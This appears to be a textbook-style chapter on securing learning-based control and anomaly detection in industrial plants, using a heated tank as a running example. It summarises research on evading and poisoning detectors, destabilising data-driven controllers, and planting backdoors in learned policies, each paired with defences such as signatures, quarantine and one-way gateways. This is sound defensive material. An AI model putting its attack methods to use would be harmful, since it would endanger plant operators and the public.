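Self-diagnosis, safety filters and learning controllers all rely on data, so a person who can change the data can change how these systems behave. The tank's data pass through five steps: the probe measures the temperature, the historian stores it, an engineer exports some of the records as a training set, a training program uses them to produce a model file, and a technician installs the model on the PLC.

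| Place | What someone could alter | Who could alter it | What the tank might then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The live reading | Anyone who can reach the probe or its cable, or a dishonest supplier | Settle at about 103 °C if the reading is 25 degrees too low and the trip fails |
| Historian | Past readings | An employee or intruder who can write to the database | Nothing until the next training, then reach 86 °C when the operator asks for 83 °C |
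| Training set | The choice of records and their labels | The engineer who prepares the data, or anyone who controls the export software | Overheat without an alarm, because a detector has learned overheating as normal |
| Model file | The learned numbers | Anyone who trains, stores or delivers the model | Behave normally until a particular reading appears, then heat at full power |
| Installed controller | Which model runs | Anyone who can use the engineering computer | Overshoot, because an old model assumes a weaker heater |

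A false live reading affects the tank within a minute, but a false record in the historian has no effect until someone trains a model on it. That is perhaps months later, when the login records that could identify the intruder may be gone.

Accidents can do the same damage. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that missing labels, misaligned time windows and carelessly merged files can leave records of an attack in supposedly normal data.

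### False readings and hidden attacks

*Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) explains that chemical processes are sensitive to false measurements because feedback control responds to those measurements immediately. An intruder who is already disturbing a process may also falsify readings to keep the alarms from going off.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured how well attackers could hide from a detector that relied on reconstruction error. The attackers could falsify some or all of the readings sent from the PLCs to the supervisory computer. One attacker knew everything about the detector, while another knew only that it used deep learning but had recorded normal plant data.

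Erba and colleagues used both a simulated water network with 43 variables and WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors in the stages they studied. The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of abnormal moments it flagged.

| Attacker's access and method | Simulated network | Real testbed |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All readings, replaced with old normal ones | 0.00 | 0.07 |
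| All readings, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All readings, without knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One PLC's readings, replaced with old normal ones | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One PLC's readings, with full knowledge of the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC's readings, without knowledge of the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings hides an attack well if the attacker controls every sensor. If the attacker controls only some of them, the old readings may not match the genuine ones around them, and the mismatch can set off alarms. Even so, the paper's table shows that replaying one PLC's readings in the simulated network cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. The paper's summary is therefore too general in stating that replay backfires whenever the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings. The outcome seems to depend on which sensors the attacker controls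 as well as how many.

In a live trial on the testbed, where the attacker controlled all the readings, the detector caught four of five unconcealed disturbances and none of the concealed ones.

More recent work uses reinforcement learning to find damage that is hard to notice. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a liquid-mixing testbed with an industrial Siemens PLC. They assumed that the attacker controlled the PLC or its remote input and output modules, or could intercept the traffic between them. The attacking software learned to time small disturbances that wore out equipment and spoiled the product while resembling normal operation.

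The attack reduced recall more when the attacker knew more about the detector. An attacker who knew nothing about how the detector worked reduced its recall by 17–28%, depending on the type of neural network. The reduction was 29–69% with partial knowledge and as much as 99.95% with full knowledge. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that check fixed physical relations. They expect the attack to work best on batch processes such as mixing and dosing, where normal variation can hide small delays.

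### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Some detectors retrain regularly because plants change, but a detector that keeps relearning what is normal can come to accept a slowly growing error. A worn probe can cause such an error by accident. Someone can also cause it deliberately by data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on data from the SWaT water-treatment plant. Their attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, and controlled one sensor, whose false values went to both the PLC and the detector. The attacker aimed to make the detector ignore a specific later attack, such as a false low water level that causes a tank to overflow, without setting off alarms in the meantime.

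The researchers tried seven attacks. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, their simpler poisoning method worked for all seven attacks and needed between one and 11 false sequences. When the detector examined 10 to 30 readings at a time, the method worked for six and needed up to 39 sequences. In separate tests on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Supplying that much data would take a long time in a real plant, and an operator or an ordinary process change could spoil the attempt.

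Kravchik and colleagues had no access to the plant, so they simulated the attacks by altering normal records. Their calculations were also too slow to run live. The experiment therefore shows that poisoning is possible for a very well-informed attacker, but it is weaker evidence of how easy poisoning would be in practice. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) had earlier found that such detectors resist poisoning better than models that classify images or malware.

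An attacker who can write to the training set needs much less patience. Ozbek and colleagues added attack records labelled as normal to SWaT training data, left the validation and test data clean, and trained 11 kinds of detector. For most of the detectors, adding 1% meant about 46 minutes of attack records among 77 hours of normal operation.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 with 1% attack records chosen at random | Largest loss in any test |
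|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares densities of nearby records | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours, which measures distance to similar records | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | Almost unchanged | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest, which separates records by random splits | 0.73 | Almost unchanged | 0.00 |

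The detector that scored best on clean data lost half its score when the training data was poisoned, while simpler ones barely changed. The test probably exaggerates the damage to detectors that compare individual records, because Ozbek and colleagues split those records at random. A poisoned training record could therefore come from the same attack as a test record, only a second apart. A nearest-neighbour detector would then match the test record to an almost identical "normal" one and raise no alarm. A new kind of attack would have no such match in the training set.

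### Designing a controller from altered records

Poisoning the data used to tune a controller can create a problem, not just hide one as poisoning a detector does. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied virtual reference feedback tuning, which calculates a controller's parameters directly from a recorded experiment without first building a model of the plant. The attacker in their study knew the tuning method and could alter the stored commands and measurements, but did not know the plant's equations.

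Researchers simulated a flexible mechanical transmission and recorded 512 data points from it. In the worst case, an attacker changed the commands by 20% of their overall size and the measurements by 5.7%. Across 512 simulations with different random commands, 88.9% of the resulting controllers were unstable. Random noise of a similar size did little harm. If the attacker left the commands alone, at most one simulation in 512 became unstable.

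Varied data protect a learning controller against accidental drift, but here they made instability more common. When the command was a single pulse and the maximum size of the changes was the same, only 1.6% of the controllers were unstable. Russo and Proutiere do not settle whether informative data generally help this kind of attacker.

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that protecting the stored commands is not enough for linear plants whose full state the sensors can measure. Their attacker alters only the stored measurements and knows neither the plant's equations nor the design method. The changes can be much larger than in the earlier study, but the false records still form one plausible history.

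False records can make every reasonable design fail. Suppose the tank's records falsely show its temperature swinging from 1 degree above 80 °C to 1.05 degrees below it in one minute at constant power. The engineer looks for a rule that changes the power by K for every degree above 80 °C. According to the records, any K between 0.005 and 0.205 would keep the tank stable. In the real tank, every K in that range adds heat when the tank is already too hot, which makes the error grow.

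With K = 0.105, in the middle of the range, the real tank heats up from 81 °C to 82, 84, 88 and 94.6 °C over four minutes. The independent safety system would have to stop it in the fifth minute.

An engineer would probably notice that no real tank behaves like the false one. But some modern methods derive the controller directly from data, and Digge and colleagues point out that this skips the modelling step in which people could spot such inconsistencies. The error would also be much harder to recognise in a plant with dozens of connected variables.

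### Why the records cannot vouch for themselves

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that no test is guaranteed to find poisoned records if it uses only the records themselves and an attacker could have rewritten some of them freely. This limit applies to software that looks for strange patterns in the records.

Suppose the tank has one temperature probe at the top and another at the bottom, and an attacker can change only the bottom probe's records. Both sets of records show 80 °C. They could be accurate records of a well-mixed tank. The tank could also be badly mixed, with the bottom always 10% further above room temperature than the top. The bottom would then really be at 86 °C, and the attacker would have changed its records to show 80 °C. Because the records are identical in both cases, no test of them can distinguish one case from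 the other.

If a controller lets the top reach 85 °C, the bottom of the second tank reaches 91.5 °C, which is above the operating limit. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend that every measurement with a hard safety limit go into protected storage. They also prove that unprotected records can't improve a controller's guaranteed worst-case performance, because the guarantee has to hold even if those records are false.

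The proposed controller starts with the protected records alone. It adds small random changes to its commands and uses live readings to learn how the protected and unprotected measurements relate. It then uses that relation to reconstruct the original unprotected records, and any difference from the stored ones reveals tampering. This works in theory for a linear plant without noise, provided the live readings have not been falsified. Until the reconstruction is complete, the controller can't guarantee that the unprotected measurements stay within their limits.

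Outside evidence can also distinguish the two cases. For example, a technician can check in a minute by lowering a thermometer to the bottom of the tank.

### Misleading inputs and hidden triggers in learned controllers

A small false reading usually has a small effect on a simple controller. The tank's ordinary rule changes the power by 0.05 per degree, so an error of half a degree changes it by 0.025. A neural network with dozens of inputs may respond much more sharply to certain combinations, and an attacker can search for those combinations.

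Misleading observations can also cause safety violations in reinforcement-learning controllers with built-in safety training. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports such violations even though the attacker did not know how the controllers worked internally.

A backdoor is a hidden response that a particular input triggers. Researchers have recently shown several ways to create one:

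- *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) poisoned the training of a policy for a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. A printed pattern triggered the hidden behaviour.
- Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, tested two attacks on policies that play Atari games. One used a compromised software component and survived complete retraining. The other altered a finished model without access to any training or test data, and evaded two leading defences.
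- Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, placed a backdoor in learned fault-detection software by poisoning 10% of its training data.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose the tank's policy switches to full power after three particular readings in a row. A probe that reads from 20.0 to 89.9 °C in steps of 0.1 has 700 possible readings, which gives 343 million sequences of three. Testing all of them at one a minute would take about 650 years.

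The evidence on reinforcement-learning controllers comes from robots and games, so it does not show how easily someone could attack the policy at a working chemical plant. Limits outside the model, such as a hardware cap on heater power, help regardless of which triggers the policy contains.

Some researchers try to make the learning resistant to false data. Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, designed a controller whose errors stay bounded under persistent attacks and disturbances, and demonstrated it on a two-jointed robot. Such a bound is useful only if it is tight enough. For example, a guarantee of staying within 15 degrees of the setpoint would not protect the tank, whose operating limit is only 10 degrees above the setpoint.

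### Theft of process knowledge

Copying a model doesn't change how the plant behaves, so no residual or alarm will reveal it. A thief may also be able to reproduce the model from logged data, without the model file. Two entries in the tank's log, a power of 0.5 at 76 °C and 0.3 at 80 °C, are enough to work out its ordinary feedback rule. Imitating a neural network takes far more entries, but the plant's data historian may hold years of them.

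Equipment can also leak information physically. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* (Zemskov, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which the sounds of an automated DNA synthesiser could reveal the DNA sequences.

Theft of the data or the model gives a competitor years of process experience for free. It also makes later attacks easier. In Pasikhani and colleagues' tests, attackers with full knowledge of the detector eliminated almost all of its recall, while attackers with less knowledge reduced it only modestly.

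Factories can restrict who may read models and logs, and encrypt them in storage and in transit. But maintenance staff, suppliers and data engineers need some of this information to do their jobs, and Zemskov and colleagues warn that insiders often have physical access to the equipment as well. A factory should therefore not rely on keeping its detector secret.

### Checking readings against other readings

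A second temperature probe helps if the first one fails by chance, but it helps less against an attacker. Redundant sensors commonly share a location, physical protection and supplier, as Kravchik and colleagues note, so someone who can tamper with one can probably tamper with both.

It is harder to fake two different kinds of measurement consistently. When the probe that reads 8 degrees too low shows a steady 88 °C, the heater runs at a power of 0.38, although by the tank equation 88 °C should need only 0.34. An electricity meter on a separate connection would reveal the difference but not its cause, because a heater that had lost about a tenth of its strength would produce the same figures.

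Software can also continuously adjust how much it relies on each sensor. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents a method that combines readings according to the estimated chance that each sensor is under attack. The method allows for a detector that misses 30% of attacks. The tests used 50 simulations for each attack scenario, and in one scenario every sensor was compromised at some point. The method still needs some uncompromised information, and a plant with one probe and no meter has no second reading to compare.

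### Signatures and traceable records

To sign a reading digitally, a probe uses a secret key to calculate a code from it. The historian checks the code with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the reading since it was signed, and a successful check also proves which device produced the reading.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a sensor reading is true. Suppose a tank is at 80 °C, but somebody cools the probe so that it measures 72 °C. The probe signs "72 °C", and the signature is valid. If the probe keeps reading 8 degrees low, the ordinary feedback rule heats the tank to about 87 °C, even though every minute's reading is correctly signed.

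The attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' study could falsify sensor readings in four ways. Signatures would expose false data sent over the cable and a substitute sensor without the right key, but not a genuine sensor that someone had reprogrammed or influenced from outside. Each signed reading also needs to include a timestamp and a sequence number, or an attacker could resend last week's genuine readings as today's.

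Old field devices often can't calculate signatures. A factory can have a nearby computer sign their readings, but that protects the readings only from that computer onward.

Provenance is the recorded history of data, including which sensor produced them, when a technician last calibrated that sensor and what software changed the values. Zemskov and colleagues stress that this history has to be accurate from the start, because an alteration at any point can undermine everything after it. Provenance is most useful after someone discovers a fault. If a technician finds that a probe has been wrong since March, engineers can identify every model that learned from its readings. Without that history, they might have to distrust every model.

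### Quarantine and robust training

A factory can quarantine new data until someone has checked them against the physical plant. For the tank, the factory might release each month's records for training only after a technician has compared the probe with a separate thermometer, since the records contain no independent measurement of the temperature.

Quarantine makes the model slightly out of date. If the heater loses 1% of its strength a week, a controller using a four-week-old model heats the tank to 82.8 °C instead of the requested 83 °C, an error most processes could tolerate. A monthly check can also miss tampering that starts after one calibration and ends before the next.

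Robust training limits how much a few bad records can affect the model. If nine experiments give an estimate of 10 for the heater's strength and a tenth gives a false 30, the average is 12 but the median is still 10. The median fails once more than half of the estimates are false. Robust methods may also discard rare but genuine records that a controller or detector might need most, such as the only emergency in the data.

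Choosing a detector that is less sensitive to contaminated data is a simple way to improve robustness. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, principal component analysis had an F1 score 0.07 lower than the best neural network on clean data, but its score fell by at most 0.05 when the data were contaminated. That looks like a good trade for a plant that can't be sure its records are clean.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested ways to protect detectors that retrain. A lower alarm threshold and longer sequences of readings both made poisoning harder, and longer sequences reduced average F1 only from 0.85 to about 0.83. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths helped more. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 false sequences to defeat the short-sequence detector, 5 to defeat the long-sequence detector and 62 to defeat both. The test covered only one pair of detectors, and lowering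 the threshold too far would bring back false alarms.

### Signed models and rollback

Engineers can sign a model file after testing it, and the controller can refuse any file without a valid signature, including one that an intruder altered during storage or delivery. But a model trained on poisoned data still gets a valid signature if it passes the tests. An intruder who steals the signing key can sign any file, so engineers should keep the key off the computers that train and install models.

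An old model still has a valid signature, even if engineers withdrew it because of a fault. The controller therefore needs a list of approved versions to stop an intruder from reinstalling the faulty one.

Rollback means returning to an earlier model when a new one turns out to be bad. Engineers have to know when the trouble began. If poisoned data entered the historian six weeks ago and the tank gets a new model every week, last week's model is probably bad too. Engineers should keep several old versions and the data used to train them.

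An old model that nobody has tampered with may still no longer fit the plant. If a technician has replaced a weak heater since the model was released, the model can take the tank past its operating limit. The simple fallback controller may be a safer choice while engineers investigate. Retraining on clean data may not remove a backdoor either, because one of the backdoors that Vyas and colleagues created came from a software component and returned with every new model. Engineers therefore need to check and version the training software as carefully as the data.

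### Federated learning between factories

A single factory may have too few records of rare events to train a good model. Federated learning lets several factories train a shared model without pooling their records. Each factory trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to a central server. The server combines them, usually by averaging, and sends the result back for another round.

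Raw records stay in each factory, which Zemskov and colleagues consider a significant protection against data breaches. The parameters can still reveal changes in production. For example, if one factory's estimate of its heater strength falls from 10 to 5, the server's operator can infer that the factory may have switched to a liquid that needs twice as much heat.

One dishonest participant can affect all the others. Suppose ten factories have identical tanks, and nine correctly report a heater strength of 10. The tenth reports −40, which brings the average down to 5. When operators at the honest factories ask for 83 °C, their controllers apply full power and their tanks reach 87 °C. A person would notice a negative heater strength, but nobody can recognise a false value among the thousands of parameters in a neural network.

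The server can limit the damage by accepting only values between 8 and 12. The dishonest factory could then lower the average only to 9.8, and the other tanks would reach 83.1 °C. Taking the median would remove its influence in this example. But these measures also suppress real differences between factories. For example, if a factory's heater really has a strength of 14, the shared model would heat its tank to 85.4 °C.

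Federated learning makes cheating harder to detect because the server can't inspect the records behind a suspicious contribution. If the factories also encrypt their contributions so that the server can read only the total, it can't easily reject individual ones. The method therefore suits companies that trust each other not to cheat but don't want to share their records. Each factory should still test the shared model on its own data before using it.

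### Digital twins as a check and a target

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a plant that receives the plant's live data. Engineers can try a new model or setpoint on the twin before using it in the plant, or compare the twin's predictions with the plant's behavior to find faults and attacks. Zemskov and colleagues cite a study by Murillo and colleagues in which altered PLC settings kept water pumps off and left a tank empty. Murillo and colleagues used a digital twin called DHALSIM to identify the problem.

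An intruder who alters the twin can make dangerous settings look safe. Suppose an intruder doubles the heat-loss rate in the heated tank's twin from 0.05 to 0.1. The twin then predicts that a steady power of 0.6 will hold the tank at 80 °C. In the real tank, that power would push the temperature towards 140 °C, and the trip would have to stop it. An intruder who only copies the twin can still use it to rehearse an attack without setting off any alarm in the plant.

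The twin is also a poor check on the controller if both rely on the same data. If a probe sends false readings to both, and the twin constantly adjusts itself to match them, the twin and the controller will agree but both be wrong. At least one of the twin's inputs should come from a separate source, such as the electricity meter. Engineers should also sign the twin's model and track its versions, as with the controller's.

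Zemskov and colleagues recommend isolating the simulation from outside access with measures such as firewalls and one-way connections. A link that carries data only from the plant to the simulation prevents an intruder in the simulation from sending commands to the plant. It also prevents the simulation from adjusting the plant automatically, so a person has to review and enter any setting the simulation recommends.

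## Protecting communication between machines

Signing records and model files doesn't protect the commands sent to the plant. If the tank's learning controller runs on its own computer, it receives a temperature reading over the network every minute and sends a power command back to the PLC. An intruder on that network can heat the tank with one forged command, without tampering with the historian or the model.

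### What a control message needs

*Security Analysis for Distributed IoT-Based Industrial Automation* (Lesi, Jakovljevic and Pajic, 2020) describes a small production line with two controllers. The first watches two conveyor belts and sends a message when a workpiece is ready on one of them. The second then moves a gripper to pick it up. A forged message sends the gripper out at the wrong moment, when it may collide with the next workpiece. An altered message sends it to the wrong belt, and a delayed or blocked one stops the line. Resending an old message does the same damage as forging one. A control message must therefore come from a genuine sender, arrive unaltered and on time, and not be a repeat of an earlier one.

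A short tag sent with each message can protect against forged and altered messages. The sender calculates the tag from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag. Without the key, an intruder can't produce a valid tag for a new or altered message.

Like signed readings, commands need both a sequence number and a time so that the receiver can tell whether they are fresh. With the number alone, an intruder could intercept a command, block everything after it, and deliver it ten minutes later as new. An expiry time prevents this if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

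A restart can undo this protection if the device loses its last number. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026), a method for PLCs to report what software they are running, addresses this by starting a new session with a new key after a restart, so messages from the old session no longer pass the check.

Authentication tags cannot make messages arrive on time. *Analysis of Industrial Device Architectures for Real-Time Operations* (2020) tested controller designs with a minimal program that switched an output on or off every millisecond. Flooding the network with traffic, which required no valid messages, made the program switch the output late or not at all.

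### Modbus and OPC UA

Modbus, which dates from 1979, is still the most widely used protocol for industrial sensors and actuators. A Modbus command contains a device number, an instruction such as "write", a memory address and a value. Nothing in the command proves who sent it. Any device that can reach the tank's PLC over the network can therefore change the heater's power setting.

Modbus has a protected version, but very few plants use it, according to Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026). His company, Bitsight, scans the internet for industrial equipment and in 2025 found around 180,000 reachable addresses a month across 15 protocols. Modbus and one building-automation protocol accounted for about half. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) reports that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption.

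OPC UA, a newer standard for exchanging data between machines of different makes, has built-in protection. Each device can hold a certificate, a file that links its name to its public key and is signed by an authority the factory has chosen. Two devices use their certificates to identify each other and agree on keys. They then communicate in one of three modes. "Sign" lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether it was altered, "SignAndEncrypt" also hides the content, and "None" provides no protection.

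The OPC Foundation's *Security* page says Germany's federal security office found no major flaws in the OPC UA specification in a 2017 review. The weak point is how people set up OPC UA.

### How often the protection is missing

Pinto's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, the newest large survey of OPC UA, covers June 2024 to June 2025. It found 14,220 devices reachable from the internet, 52% of which let anyone connect without a password or certificate. Of the 11,206 that listed their security modes, 80% offered "None" and 29% offered nothing else. About 74% offered only outdated protection or none.

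Many of the 80% of servers that offer the unprotected mode "None" also offer a protected mode, which clients can be set to use. Pinto therefore goes too far in writing that the 80% transmit data in plaintext. Leaving "None" available is still a risk, because an intruder can use it.

Some of the devices are probably decoys or research machines. Pinto suspects that many of the roughly 800 running two open-source libraries are, but those 800 make up under 6% of the total, so removing them would change the results little. A bigger limitation is that the survey could cover only devices exposed to the internet, a setup vendors advise against. Servers behind a firewall may have better settings, or worse ones if engineers rely on the firewall.

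Earlier scans found similar problems. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2020) reported that 92% of reachable deployments were badly configured. Several hundred devices shared one certificate, so an attacker who extracted the secret key from one could impersonate the rest. Of the 1,114 servers, 26% had security switched off or relied on outdated cryptography, and another 35% applied sound settings incorrectly (Dahlmanns, 2024). *Missed Opportunities* (2022) reported a scan for ten industrial protocols, in which 42% of the hosts that supported encrypted connections had security deficits. The surveys used different criteria, so they can't show whether practice has improved, but adopting a secure protocol has clearly not been enough to secure these systems.

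### Why plants leave it off

Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises interviews with operators in five sectors, including chemicals and food, which CISA published in February 2026. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component itself. Many operators assumed that security meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

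For most control traffic, signing matters more than encryption. An intruder who changes a temperature reading from 80 °C to 55 °C can cause the controller to overheat the tank, but seeing the reading reveals only a little about the process. CISA therefore recommends signing operational technology (OT) traffic broadly and encrypting it selectively, for example when it contains passwords or leaves the site.

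Certificates introduce a danger because they expire. Operators told CISA they feared that a device would discard a critical safety message because of an expired certificate. Some considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later. That keeps the plant running, but it also lets an attacker use a stolen certificate after it has expired.

Equipment that can't sign its messages needs outside protection. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026), a joint paper by FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, which maintain such protocols, gives three patterns: isolate the old network completely, put a secure gateway in front of it, or use a protocol with built-in security. Messages on the wire behind a gateway can still be forged. All three patterns assume that doors and cabinets are locked.

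### What authentication costs in time

The best recent delay measurements come from a laboratory model of an electrical substation, where the most urgent messages must arrive within about 3 milliseconds, or 6 for a round trip. *RTS-ABAC* (2026) placed a small computer in front of each device to authenticate messages and check who may send what, and timed 5,000 round trips for each method.

| Protection | Mean round trip | Round trips within 6 ms |
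|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 ms | 100% |
| Permission check only | 2.20 ms | 99.9% |
| Permission check and shared-key tag | 2.28 ms | 99.8% |
| Permission check and Ed25519 signature | 10.5 ms | 0% |
| Permission check and RSA signature | 12.2 ms | 0% |

The tag itself added less than a tenth of a millisecond. Public-key signatures, which need no shared secret, exceeded the time limit every time. Even with the tag, nine messages in 5,000 were late. That is one every 1.3 seconds at this test's message rate, so the receiving device has to handle an occasional late message.

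Other tests produced the same ranking, though their hardware differs too much to compare the figures directly. *Integrity Enhancing Protocols* (Valme, Beauchaine and colleagues, 2024), a study for nuclear plants, found that shared-key tags performed best when a system only needs to detect altered messages. When Das and colleagues added one tag to every cycle of a PLC program, the median execution time rose from 0.13 to 5.4 microseconds, about a two-thousandth of the 10-millisecond cycle. In tests between two commercial PLCs, *Secure Links* (2021) measured 1.87 milliseconds for lightweight authentication and 3.03 for TLS, the method that protects web traffic.

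Agreeing on keys took far longer in that test, between 373 and 493 milliseconds. A connection does this only when it starts, but if it had to restart during production, a control loop with a 10-millisecond cycle would miss at least 37 cycles.

The tank's controller could use any of these methods, because even a half-second delay is less than 1% of its one-minute cycle. A motion controller with a 1-millisecond cycle could use only the tags that are quickest to compute, and probably only on suitable hardware. Preparation helps controllers with cycle times between these two. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (Tefek, Esiner and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing the sender's cryptographic work in advance, so that none remains when there is a message to send.

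When two machines share a key, both can produce the same tag, so after an accident an investigator can't tell from a tag which of them wrote the message. Signatures avoid this problem. For their software reports, Das and colleagues add a second tag made with a key that only the device knows. The receiving computer collects a batch of reports and signs the whole batch before the device reveals its key. Anyone can then check the second tags, but nobody can use the revealed key to alter the signed batch. Signing once per batch instead of once per report cut the receiving computer's work by a factor of 90.

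### Late, lost and repeated messages

Delay harms a control loop even when every message is genuine and unaltered, because the controller corrects an error that has since changed. With prompt readings, the tank's feedback rule corrects a drop to 76 °C in about three minutes. If each reading arrives one minute late, the temperature overshoots to 81.2 °C and the correction takes six minutes. If each arrives three minutes late, the temperature never settles. Its swings grow for about an hour, until it moves between roughly 73 and 88 °C, just short of the operating limit.

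A lost command can be worse. At 76 °C the rule sets the power to 0.5, which is right for one minute. If the connection then fails and the PLC keeps applying the last command, the tank passes 90 °C in the eighth minute and reaches the trip limit after about eleven minutes. The usual remedy is a time-out. If the PLC receives no valid command for two minutes, it switches to its own simple rule, and the tank has by then reached only 80.3 °C.

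An intruder can defeat the time-out by blocking the real commands and replaying an old "power 0.5" message every minute. The PLC keeps receiving correctly tagged messages, and the tank overheats just as if the connection had failed. The time-out works only if the PLC ignores replayed messages.

### From formal analysis to wireless and cloud control

Engineers can work through such cases by hand for one tank, but not for a line with dozens of controllers. Lesi and colleagues proposed using software to check the cases instead. They model each controller as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to show the system's state. Ordinary control programs allow only one next step at each point, so the researchers convert them to a form that allows several, because an attacker may act at any moment. A verification tool then searches for any series of attacks that leads to a forbidden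 state, such as the gripper moving with no workpiece ready. If it finds one, engineers protect the affected message and run the search again.

The attacker in this model controls the whole network and knows the state of every controller, but can't take over a controller. A proof therefore rules out network attacks on the modelled line but doesn't cover compromised controllers.

Das and colleagues considered a dishonest controller and tested their protocol against a list of 27 attacks. One attack exposed a flaw in an earlier version that let the controller discard one report and insert another without leaving a gap in the numbering. They fixed it by committing to each device's reports separately. Testing against a list can't rule out other attacks, but the researchers also ran the protocol on five physical controllers.

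Wireless links lose messages even when nobody attacks them. Baumann, Mager and colleagues (2020), in *Wireless Control for Smart Manufacturing*, designed the controller and the radio network together so that they could prove the loop stable. Their network relays messages from node to node and still closes the loop within tens of milliseconds. They demonstrated it with ten inverted pendulums, which fall over if corrections come too late. The proof covers stability but not security, which they list among the challenges of going wireless. A modern radio network does not guarantee that messages are protected either. *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA* (2026), which deals with private 5G networks, notes that plants may run OPC UA unencrypted for speed or compatibility.

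Cloud control adds a distant computer whose response time also varies. In *Cloud-Fog Automation*, Jin, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype with uses ranging from continuous regulation to coordinating several robots. They warn that lost commands or late position updates could make robots collide. In their design, if the network or the cloud falters, software moves urgent tasks to computers nearer the machines. The move has to finish before the plant needs the next command, so a local fallback controller is still needed.

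A plant is safer if the cloud sends it only values that can stay in force without doing harm. If the PLC runs the feedback rule and the cloud sends only setpoints, the PLC keeps the tank at its last setpoint, perhaps 81 °C, until a failed connection is repaired. If the cloud sends heater power directly, a failed connection leaves the PLC with a command that may be wrong within minutes.

### One-way gateways and push-based transfer

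A learning system needs a lot of data from the plant, but it usually doesn't need to open a connection into the plant to get it. CISA recommends that OT systems push data out and keep incoming connections to a minimum. In push-based transfer, a computer at the plant opens the connection, sends the latest readings and closes it. The learning system therefore has no standing connection that an intruder could use to enter the plant.

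An ordinary network connection still carries replies, and a flaw in the plant's sending software could let a malicious reply do damage. A data diode blocks replies in hardware. A typical one has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a light detector on the other, so no data can travel back.

With a diode, the receiver can't report a missing record or ask for it again. The plant can number its records so that gaps are visible, and send each record twice. If the link loses 1% of transmissions at random, both copies are lost for about one record in 10,000. A diode also doesn't stop data from leaking outward, since its purpose is to carry data outward.

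### A narrow way back

A learning system that only receives data can't control anything. If the factory forbids every return connection, someone will eventually carry settings or a new model into the plant on a memory stick, and CISA lists removable media as a significant route for attack. A deliberate, narrow return connection is easier to check than memory sticks.

For the tank, the learning system could place one signed message containing a proposed setpoint, a sequence number and an expiry time in a mailbox outside the plant. Every ten minutes, a gateway computer at the plant would collect the message over a connection that it opens itself. The gateway would check the signature, sequence number and expiry time, and reject any setpoint that is not a single value between 78 and 82 °C. It would then write an accepted setpoint to one memory address in the PLC. CISA describes write permissions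 for individual data points, which the PLC can use to prevent the gateway from writing to any other address.

This path can carry only 41 values, in steps of 0.1 °C. An intruder who takes over the learning system and its signing key can only choose among those values. The ten-minute interval also prevents rapid switching between permitted setpoints, which could make the tank's temperature swing. The gateway can hold more consequential changes until a person approves them.

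A range check works for a setpoint because a setpoint is one number with an obvious safe range. Range checks can't verify the thousands of numbers in a new model, so even a correctly signed model must pass a set of tests, called an update gate, before it may control the plant.

The range check is also the only gateway check that would stop a genuine but dangerous command. If the learning system has learned from a faulty probe and proposes 105 °C, the message still has the right sender, unaltered content, a new number and a valid time, so a secure channel without a range check would deliver it. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges by reprogramming their controllers, exploited this kind of weakness. According to Umbelino, it took over the engineering computer and inserted its own code into programming sessions that the PLC already accepted. Signed messages alone would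 not have stopped it if the hijacked computer held the signing key.

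## Securing control of the whole factory

A hijacked computer with a valid signing key can send commands that every receiver accepts. No factory can rule out such a takeover, but engineers can limit what each computer can command. The tank's learning system only needs to propose setpoints, so the network should prevent it from rewriting the PLC's program or reaching the safety system.

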